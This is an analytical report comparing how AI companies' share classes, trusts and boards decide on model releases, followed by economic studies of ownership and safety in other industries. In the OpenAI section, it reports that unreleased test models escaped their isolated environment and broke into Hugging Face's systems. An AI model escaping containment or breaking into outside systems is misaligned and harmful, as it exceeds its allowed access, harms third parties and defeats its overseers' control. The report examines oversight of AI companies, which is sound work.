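Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation, but that legal form alone would have left investors to choose the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company's main innovation was to add a trust that holds a special class of shares. The November 2026 stock-market listing added two more special classes, one for the founders and one for employees. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes in all.

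| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
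| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Class F share is voted as a majority of the seven co-founders decides, so four of them can control it. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, and Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares of all kinds. Four people who together own about 6% of the company can therefore decide any general vote that needs a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders.

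Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still help direct the Class F share. Founders lose their place if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or engage in conduct that counts as "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. Once they have donated, the founders will be close to the situation that worried Bebchuk and Kastiel, in which people with many votes bear little of the cost of their mistakes. By Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, they will also gain little from skimping on safety.

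Class N shares generally become Class A shares if Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but that only divides the same 49.9% among more holders. According to Lichtenberg, a Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company. The fund is separate from the trust and has no general vote either.

Class E has no economic value, but it may matter in a crisis. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes it as a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues, while Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes it as a vote on specified protections.

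Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zinner explains that trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Ordinary shareholders have no vote on who the trustees are.

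The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, and the prospect of a well-paid job there is a financial interest even for a trustee who owns no shares.

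Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Anthropic sends them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model, but they may struggle to judge whether the tests behind those reports were good enough. Gad Weiss raised the same doubt about independent guardians in general.

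### How a dispute over a release would run

If the trust's directors wanted to withhold a new model and the founders wanted to sell it, the trustees could not order Anthropic to hold it back. Popular AI notes that Anthropic told investors the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block major decisions. To block a release, the trust would have to act through the directors it elects.

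Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of the three board seats filled by the general vote. If the trust's four directors vote together, they win four to three and can instruct the managers to withhold the model. If Dario Amodei refused, the four could replace him as chief executive.

The founders could not remove the four directors, because that power belongs to the trust. They could replace the third director whom the general vote elects, but that would not give them a majority. They could also vote down a merger or a change to the charter, but neither would get the model released.

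Under Delaware's usual rules, a charter change needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so neither the founders nor the trust's directors could drop Anthropic's public benefit status if the other group objected. Only the board votes on the release itself.

The founders would win that vote if one of the trust's directors changed sides. The trustees could dismiss the director and elect another, but they would first have to agree and find a replacement, and customers might be using the model by then. Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If someone outside the trust withheld that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats.

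An empty seat weakens the trust in the same way. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the trust's majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Jay Kreps, another director elected by the trust, resigned in May. The pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty on 7 October. For about five months, the trust had a right to four seats but had only three directors on a board of six.

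The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director with no conflict of interest. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis over a release that summer, the founders would have won without using any special power. The trust had lost its board majority after only about a month.

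The structure does not always favour caution. If the founders wanted to withhold a model and the trust's directors wanted to sell it, the directors would win that vote too. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they may weigh the revenue lost by waiting and any harm to patients or researchers who would have benefited from the model. The trust ensures that people without a financial stake choose most of the directors, but those directors may not be cautious.

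### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long suspected that investors could abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the trust agreement could easily leave the trust with no practical power, even if nobody who wrote the agreement intended that. The post cited OpenAI as a reason not to assume that real power in an AI company matches what is on paper.

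In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the company's trust arrangement, which Fried and Reiter considered a point in its favour. But when loops read the charter in force before the listing, it found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required large majorities of several classes of shareholders and the trust's consent. loops concluded that any means of ending the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Two weeks later, Bilanz also described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

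The October filing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can do so together, but neither group can do it alone, and people who bought shares on the stock exchange have no say. If that is the whole arrangement, a power that once belonged to outside investors now belongs to people who work at the company.

Founders who lost the board vote in the dispute over the model could therefore appeal to their staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a reason to think they would succeed, since employees with shares gain when the company grows, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive in 2023. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might be harder to persuade than a group of investment funds. Even so, the trust's directors would have to consider the staff's likely reaction before they voted, so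 the power to overrule them could affect their decision even if no one used it.

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors without the founders' 50.1%. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

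That may take decades. The draft filing described by Reuters counted the founders' successors as well as the founders. If the final charter also counts successors, the founders' share could outlast the founders.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, and a charity controls OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026.

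The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain describes only the appointment power as "sole", which leaves open whether other shareholders could also remove a director. If they could, the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry almost no votes.

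On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider losses to shareholders. Anthropic's directors have no such rule, so if delaying a model would cost $1 billion, they may weigh that loss against the danger of releasing it.

Under this rule, a director could still justify the decision shareholders would want without citing their interests, by arguing that releasing a useful model benefits humanity or that OpenAI needs the $1 billion to continue its mission. An outsider would find it hard to prove that the director was really thinking about money.

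The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's board would have voted to go ahead. Anthropic's trust has no equivalent power, and its trustees can stop a model only if a majority of Anthropic's board agrees.

Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had kept some of its commitments but that others were incomplete or impossible to check from outside.

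| What OpenAI agreed to | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | In force, but OpenAI had not confirmed that this would survive a stock-market listing |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | In force, but OpenAI had not explained which issues count |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee had delayed models, according to its chair's court testimony |
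| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had not named one |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | The first report had not appeared |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | OpenAI had not made clear which directors it counts as independent |
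| The company adopts the OpenAI Charter as its principles | OpenAI had not described how it would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project close to building AGI |

The missing director and report were not overdue in September. The company had until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to appoint the director, and the first report was due at about the same time.

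The second director matters because the two boards are almost identical. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's, so the committee's other members oversee a company they also direct. Since the restructuring, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

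If the committee halted a model, the company's managers could ask the Foundation's board to intervene. A nonprofit's board can usually change who sits on its committees, and nearly everyone on this board would also be a director of the company that wanted to release the model. The Foundation's other remedy is to replace the company's directors, but that would require most of its own directors to vote themselves off the company's board. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to attend yearly training on their separate duties, but those directors would still be a majority of the Foundation's board.

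OpenAI's guardian has stronger powers than Anthropic's but is less independent. Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its board and, under the arrangements described, have no stake in its profits, but they cannot directly stop a release.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how far the committee's authority goes. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is plainly a safety issue, but a contract with the Pentagon might not count as one, and neither might a new training method that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the contract terms and the board resolution that define the committee's powers.

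Internal tests raise the same problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were unreleased, so a power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented this. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. It also found that OpenAI's main safety framework, unchanged since April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to stop a model.

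The definition of a safety issue also affects content moderation. If OpenAI treats a rule on sexual content or political argument as a safety issue, its directors cannot consider the rule's effect on revenue. If it treats the rule as an ordinary product decision, they can weigh revenue against other considerations, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. OpenAI's legal structure could therefore keep revenue out of decisions about testing for dangerous capabilities while allowing it to influence most decisions about what ChatGPT may say.

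### A director who objects at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX

Directors of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no trust or foundation to support them. They may still vote to delay a dangerous product, and as Weiss noted, courts seldom second-guess such decisions. The companies differ more in what can happen to a director after such a vote.

At Microsoft, a director who objected to a release would have to persuade a majority of the board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Managers cannot remove the director. The rest of the board could decline to renominate the director at the next annual election, but shareholders would have the final say, with one vote per share. Large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock would have great influence over the result. If those funds cared about damage to the other companies they own, as the theory of diversified shareholders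 suggests, their votes could protect a cautious director.

Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the ten-vote shares, but they have a majority only when they vote together. If they disagreed about a director, the other shareholders would decide. Neither founder is chief executive, so a director who opposed releasing a Gemini model would first be arguing with the managers, and might win the founders' support. The founders could also replace a board that held back a product they wanted.

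Meta's directors are in a weaker position because Mark Zuckerberg, the person they would have to stop, controls their election. A majority of the board could legally order him to withhold a model, or could dismiss him as chief executive. He could then use his 61% of the votes to elect new directors, who could reverse the decision and reappoint him. The board can delay him and make a disagreement embarrassing, but it cannot win a long dispute.

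The same is true at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has about 82% of the votes. SpaceX's directors also have less procedural protection than Meta's, because the committee that nominates them does not have to be fully independent. Meta's independent committee might help a dissenting director keep a nomination, but not win an election against Zuckerberg's votes.

SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies under Nasdaq's rules, but that label indicates little about a board. One person can choose every director at SpaceX. Anthropic qualifies because of its founders' votes, but a director elected by its trust does not need those votes to stay.

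A director who has lost an argument can still resign. American securities rules require a listed company to report when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and to publish any letter the director writes about it. At Meta or SpaceX, that publicity may be a dissenting director's strongest form of influence. The rules do not apply to OpenAI while it remains private.

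### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to consider people other than shareholders. But under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

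At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, the $2 million stake needed to sue was about 22,500 shares, so thousands of funds and wealthy individuals could qualify. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the required 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft could each sue alone, but an employee with $10 million in shares would need a great many others to join. A stock-market listing would lower the stake needed to enforce OpenAI's public duty from $17 billion to $2 million, although a listing is usually seen as a threat to the company's mission.

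Anthropic's trust does not appear to hold enough stock to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. It owns one share out of about 17 billion, and that share has no economic value. If the trustees thought such neglect was happening, they could replace the four directors they elect, but they would need another shareholder to bring a lawsuit.

Any shareholder who did sue would probably lose. Under the statute, directors satisfy the duty if they were properly informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. A board that read and discussed the safety reports would almost certainly pass that test whether it released the model or withheld it. The duty therefore does little to restrain careless directors, though it protects cautious ones from shareholders who wanted more profit.

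Lawsuits over directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's have been very rare since Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and there is no well-known judgment that directors struck the wrong balance. One likely reason is that only shareholders can sue, and they often lose money when a company favours the public. A fund that owned shares across the whole market might have a motive to sue if it feared that one company's AI model would damage its other holdings.

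Shareholders of any Delaware corporation, whether or not it is a public benefit corporation, can also sue directors who fail to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to its business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder had alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar claim might succeed against an AI company whose directors never asked for the results of its safety tests. It would be much weaker against directors who read alarming results and approved the release anyway, because the duty is mainly to have a working system of oversight and to respond to warnings in good faith.

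OpenAI also answers to the two attorneys general, who own no shares and can act for the public. They are better placed than any investor to insist that OpenAI follow the mission-only rule or appoint the missing nonprofit director. They could also agree to relax the terms. Fried told Fortune that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked them to modify the October 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

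## Studies of ownership and safety in other industries

Charters and share terms show who may stop a release, but not how owners use their power. This comparison covers only nine AI companies, and three of them have changed their structure since October 2025, so statistics cannot show it either. Economists studying older American industries have had thousands of power stations, factories, nursing homes and television stations to compare.

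Even large samples can mislead, because companies choose when to list on a stock exchange and investors choose what to buy. If a fund buys nursing homes that are already badly run, its homes will have more deaths than others even if the fund changes nothing. The better studies follow the same workplace before and after a sale, or look for chance differences in timing or geography that influenced who owned it.

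### Pollution by listed and private companies

Shive and Forster (2019) examined whether listed companies pollute more than private ones in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*. They matched company accounts with US Environmental Protection Agency records for 2007 to 2016. They chose greenhouse gases because the whole world shares the harm and the polluter bears almost none of it. They separated independent private companies from those owned by private equity funds. These funds buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money that the company must repay, and usually aim to sell within three to seven years.

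Shive and Forster found that independent private companies emitted about 33% less than listed companies, after adjusting for industry, state, year, revenue, assets, debt and equipment. Among the largest emitters, the gap was 72%. Companies owned by private equity funds polluted about as much as listed ones, although the sample included few of them. The gap between independent and listed companies remained when Shive and Forster paired each private company with a listed one of similar size in the same industry.

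These figures depend heavily on the adjustments. Without them, listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue than private ones. Among electric utilities, where Shive and Forster could adjust for the power generated, the gap was only about a fifth, and it halved when they also accounted for the age of the generators. Private utilities had newer equipment, but it was unclear whether they had bought it to pollute less. Only 21 companies with emissions data switched between private and listed status. They tended to emit less while private, but companies usually change in many other ways when they make such a switch.

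"Private" also covers very different owners. The most common private energy companies in the sample were cooperatives, which are owned by their customers. A cooperative has little in common with a start-up that depends on venture capital, or with DeepSeek, which has one founder in charge.

Listed companies in which mutual funds owned 10 percentage points more of the shares emitted about 10% less pollution. The theory of diversified shareholders predicts this, but the funds may have bought shares in companies that were already cleaner. Concentrating power in one person did not seem to reduce pollution. Companies whose chief executive also chaired the board emitted no less than others, and companies with larger boards emitted less.

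### Companies that almost went public

Companies often go public just after a breakthrough, so their next few years might look disappointing even if going public had no effect. To account for this, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed a stock-market offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Both groups had wanted to go public and had reached a similar stage.

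That comparison is also flawed, because a company may withdraw its offering when its prospects worsen. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. Suppose two similar software companies file in the same year, one during a calm spring and the other just before a slump. The first is likely to list and the second to stay private, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst (Stanford GSB, 2013).

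The method fails if a falling market harms research directly, for instance by making funding scarce. Bernstein checked whether Nasdaq movements at other times, when no listing depended on them, predicted later innovation, and found that they did not.

Going public reduced citations to a company's own patents by about 40% over five years but did not change the number of patents it produced. (Bernstein's 2011 draft put the fall at 50%.) Skilled inventors left, and the work of those who stayed became less original. The newly listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies. After five years, patents from these acquisitions made up almost a third of the buyers' total and were better than those the buyers now produced themselves.

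Like patents, safety tests are hard for investors to value and cost money long before they bring any benefit. Bernstein found some evidence that managers of listed companies avoid risky research because they worry about their careers. If safety research suffers in the same way, its quality could fall after a company lists, even if the number of published papers does not. Bernstein also considered a more innocent explanation, that companies with new capital turn from inventing products to selling them.

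### Injuries when profits only just meet the forecast

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' quarterly profits, and a company's share price can drop sharply if it misses a forecast by even a small amount. eBay's shares fell 22% when its results for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether managers who strain to avoid a miss put workers at risk. They combined company accounts with injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Their sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces owned by 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a reprint of Caskey and Ozel's own summary.

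Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company exactly met or just beat its earnings forecast than when it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). If bad management alone explained the injuries, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had the highest rates. Higher rates at companies that only just reached their forecasts are what one would expect if managers were cutting corners to reach them.

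Injuries at these companies rose with heavier workloads and with cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone, which includes training and supervision. A sudden rush of orders might explain part of this, since it could both lift profits just past the forecast and tire workers, but it would less easily explain the spending cuts.

Caskey and Ozel found that the effect was weaker where injuries cost the company more, namely in states with expensive workers' compensation and among companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. It was also weaker in industries with strong unions, which negotiate safety rules and make sure employers follow them.

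Other evidence suggests that attention from stock analysts can protect workers. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. Those companies invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it, and their managers discussed it with investors more often. The link between analyst coverage and fewer injuries was strongest where unions were weak, which suggests that analysts may partly substitute for unions.

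Both results can be true. Analysts who ask about accidents give managers a reason to prevent them, but their forecasts also give managers a reason to cut training in a bad quarter. For a listed AI company, the effect may depend on whether analysts ask about safety testing.

### Private equity in factories and nursing homes

If pressure from the stock market causes injuries, taking a company private should reduce them. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examines private equity buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. It compares each workplace at these companies with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that private equity had not bought, over the four years before and after the buyout. Injury rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the buyouts.

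Yearly injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the comparison group. For an average workplace of 448 people, that meant about three or four fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year, which is plausible if new working practices take time to have an effect. New owners might have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, so Cohn and colleagues also checked the results of surprise OSHA inspections. Inspectors found serious violations 22% to 29% less often after the purchases. Job cuts do not seem to explain the improvement either, because they were mostly at workplaces that were already fairly safe.

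Injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that had shown signs of short-term pressure, such as heavy analyst coverage and shareholders who traded often. A former private equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that funds sometimes planned for two years of lower earnings, adding that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injury rates did not change when funds bought companies that were already private, although that sample was small. The benefit may therefore have come more from leaving the stock market than from private equity ownership itself.

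The opposite happened in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity funds bought 1,674. It used records for 4.2 million short-stay patients of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. In a simple comparison before and after each purchase, deaths rose by only about 2%.

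After a purchase, homes also admitted healthier patients, who are cheaper to look after, and this hid some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this using the distance between patients and homes. Patients usually choose a home close to where they live, half of them within 4.8 miles, and living near a fund-owned home has little to do with how ill someone is. Among patients who went to such a home because it was close, the death rate during the stay and the next 90 days was 11% higher. About one patient in six dies in that period, so the increase is roughly 18 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10%, or 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years.

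After investment funds bought them, nursing homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3%. They hired more registered nurses for the sickest patients, whose care did not seem to get worse. More patients lost mobility or reported worsening pain. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. The method cannot fully rule out that funds chose homes that were about to decline, but death rates did not appear to be rising before the purchases.

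Other research on nursing homes is less negative. A study of five chains in Ohio, which Gupta and colleagues discuss, found little evidence of worse care, though it did not examine deaths. Two other studies found that homes owned by private equity handled Covid-19 as well as or better than other homes.

### Why the same kind of owner had opposite effects

The studies' findings differ partly because the funds replaced different owners. In the study of injuries, the funds took over from stock-market investors, and the companies no longer faced quarterly forecasts. The nursing-home study compared funds with for-profit owners in general, many of whom had never faced such forecasts. A fund that plans to sell in five years may be more patient than stock-market investors but less patient than a family that expects to run a home for decades.

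An owner's effect on safety also depends on who pays for the harm. When a worker is injured, the employer loses work time, pays higher insurance premiums and is sometimes fined, so a fund that wants to sell a company at a high price has reason to prevent injuries. Cohn and colleagues found that companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. A restaurant can also lose customers if its kitchen is dirty, and the same paper cites research showing that restaurants' health inspection results improved after private equity purchases.

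Nursing homes lose much less by giving poor care. The government supplies about 75% of their revenue and pays a fixed amount per day regardless of quality. Homes that received more of their income from Medicare had the largest declines in quality. Patients are often frail or confused, and their families cannot easily judge a home from outside. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which private equity owners increased nurses' hours where homes had many competitors and cut them where homes had few.

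Regulators inspect nursing homes and publish a rating of one to five stars. Ratings fell after private equity firms bought homes, but patients hardly respond to the ratings, and the daily payments homes received did not depend on them. Measuring quality protects people only if the owner loses something when the results are bad.

Greenhouse gas emissions fit the same pattern. Regulators measured them carefully, but emitting them cost companies little, and private equity funds did no better than listed companies at limiting them.

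More debt was associated with worse outcomes in all three studies. Quality fell most in nursing homes with large financial liabilities, and injuries fell less after purchases that used more borrowed money. Among the biggest polluters, companies with more debt had higher emissions. These findings don't prove that debt was the cause, but large debt payments leave a company with less to spend on anything it can postpone.

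### Founders with extra votes

Most of the good evidence on dual-class companies concerns harm to their own shareholders. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, 2009) measured the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits at American companies. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more and made more acquisitions that lowered the company's value. This supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry that controlling founders bear too little of the cost of their mistakes. It does not show whether such companies are more dangerous to the public, since a founder who overpays for a takeover might still insist on safe products.

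*Firm Ownership and Pollution*, a theoretical paper, focuses on how large a stake the shareholder who can decide a vote holds. A large shareholder bears much of the cost of preventing pollution but breathes the same air as everyone else, so small shareholders want the company to spend more on prevention than large ones do. If SpaceX spent $1 billion to protect the public, Elon Musk would bear about $460 million of it through his 46% stake, while Mark Zuckerberg would bear $130 million of the same expense at Meta. On this theory, SpaceX should be less careful than Meta.

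Shive and Forster found that private companies polluted less than listed ones. This seems to contradict the theory, because private companies usually have fewer and larger owners. But many of the private companies in their sample were cooperatives with thousands of small owners, which fits the theory. Their data cannot show whether the private companies polluted less because they were private or because many of them had small owners.

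### Who decides what a television station reports

Local television offers the closest parallel to a change in what a chatbot may say. In a 2019 paper that Stanford GSB describes, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied a small group of stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group acquired in September 2017. Sinclair is a listed company whose controlling family holds shares with ten votes each. Martin and McCrain used transcripts to compare these stations with others in the same cities, before and after the sale, so that differences in local audiences or in the news itself could not explain any change they found.

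After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of airtime for national politics rose by about three percentage points, or a quarter of its usual level, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. The language of political coverage also moved to the right, by about the difference between a typical station and a clearly conservative one. The stations gained no viewers, so Sinclair was probably not responding to demand.

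Saving money may explain part of the change, though it does less to explain the shift to the right. Sinclair can show one national report on many stations, whereas each local story needs its own reporter. Its new stations gave more time to national news, including scandals about the Trump administration, which an owner who cared only about helping conservatives would have avoided covering.

In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) examined 216 purchases by Sinclair and two other listed companies, Nexstar and Gray, to test whether any large owner would have made the same changes as Sinclair. Sinclair cut coverage of local places and politicians by about 10%, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no clear difference. Averaging the three would make ownership seem unimportant. The only change Sinclair and Nexstar shared was showing more advertisements.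 The March 2026 version of the paper still compares stations in the same market.

Business news changed in the same way as political news. Dyer, Lang and Oh (2025) found in *Media Conglomeration, Local News, and Capital Market Consequences* that stations covered local companies less after Sinclair bought them, and that their reports became more alike.

Viewers barely reacted when Sinclair bought a station, and Martin and colleagues could rule out an audience loss of more than about 2.7%. When customers do not leave, an owner can follow its own preferences without losing much business. The results match the prediction that companies under a strong owner will differ widely, and suggest that knowing which company owns a chatbot is more useful than knowing that the company is publicly traded.

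### How far the findings carry over to AI

None of the nine AI companies belongs to a private equity fund, so the effects of such funds do not apply to them directly. But who notices a harm and how much it costs the company may matter for them too.

| Harm in these studies | Who notices it | What it costs the company | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries | Workers, insurers and inspectors | Lost work, premiums, fines | Faults that business customers report, such as invented facts |
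| Poor nursing care | Regulators, but few patients | Little, because daily payments are fixed | Hasty testing before a release |
| Greenhouse gases | Regulators and scientists | Very little | A slightly higher risk of disaster for everyone |
| Less local news | Few viewers | Few lost viewers | Gradual changes in how a chatbot discusses politics |

Ownership should therefore matter least for faults that drive customers away, since any owner would want to fix them. It could matter more for testing for dangerous capabilities, which customers cannot judge. A chatbot's political slant probably falls between the two, because a bank that buys an AI service may notice a change and complain, but an individual user sees only their own conversations and has nothing to compare them with.

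The findings on debt apply most directly to SpaceX, which has large loans. Anthropic's long-term supplier contracts, like loans, create bills that it must pay even in a bad year. Meta's advertising profits give it less reason to economise on testing.

A company can get better at preventing falls and cuts while the danger of an explosion grows. Cohn and colleagues mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Managers under pressure to save money had cut a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets two years in a row. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had taken its falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Similarly, an AI company that reduces everyday errors may not be reducing the chance of a rare catastrophe.

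Direct statistics on catastrophes will not be available in time to help. If an AI company had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a certain kind of owner raised that risk by 11%, the same proportion as in nursing homes, a researcher would need more than 100,000 years of company records for each kind of owner to detect the difference reliably. Nine companies together produce only nine such years of records each calendar year.

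Medicare records show which nursing home each patient stayed in and when they died. After a disaster involving AI, however, investigators might not be able to tell which company contributed to it, because someone who planned an attack with a chatbot's help might also have used textbooks, search engines and a second company's model. Chen and Wittry (2026) point to a similar problem with opioids in *Production and Externalities*, where aggressive marketing caused social costs far greater than the drug companies' legal liabilities.

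Researchers can instead measure what companies do to prevent harm, as Gupta and colleagues did with nurses' hours. At AI companies, they could compare how many people work on safety, how long testers have with a finished model, and whether that time shrinks before a funding round or an earnings report. Nurses' hours are a useful measure because other research links them to patients' survival, but nobody has yet shown how much an extra week of testing reduces the risk from an AI model.

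## Content moderation at Twitter before and after its sale

Sinclair's purchases of television stations showed that a new owner can change what a station reports without losing viewers. The sale of Twitter, the social network now called X, is a closer parallel to AI because it affected the rules on what people may say. Until October 2022, Twitter was a listed company with one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. On 27 October, Elon Musk bought it for $44 billion and took it off the stock exchange. Other investors contributed, and banks lent about $13 billion, which Twitter itself had to repay. Twitter had the same users and software and most of the same advertisers the next day, so the sale is the nearest thing to an experiment on how owners affect moderation.

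### What changed under Musk

Musk had promised fewer restrictions on speech and a crackdown on automated accounts. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the company's workers then left through layoffs or resignations, including many on the trust and safety teams that enforced the rules. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that X had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide, and its trust and safety engineers by 80%. The layoffs were still costing money in 2025, when restructuring charges at SpaceX, which now owns X, rose by $274 million, mainly because of settlements with former Twitter employees.

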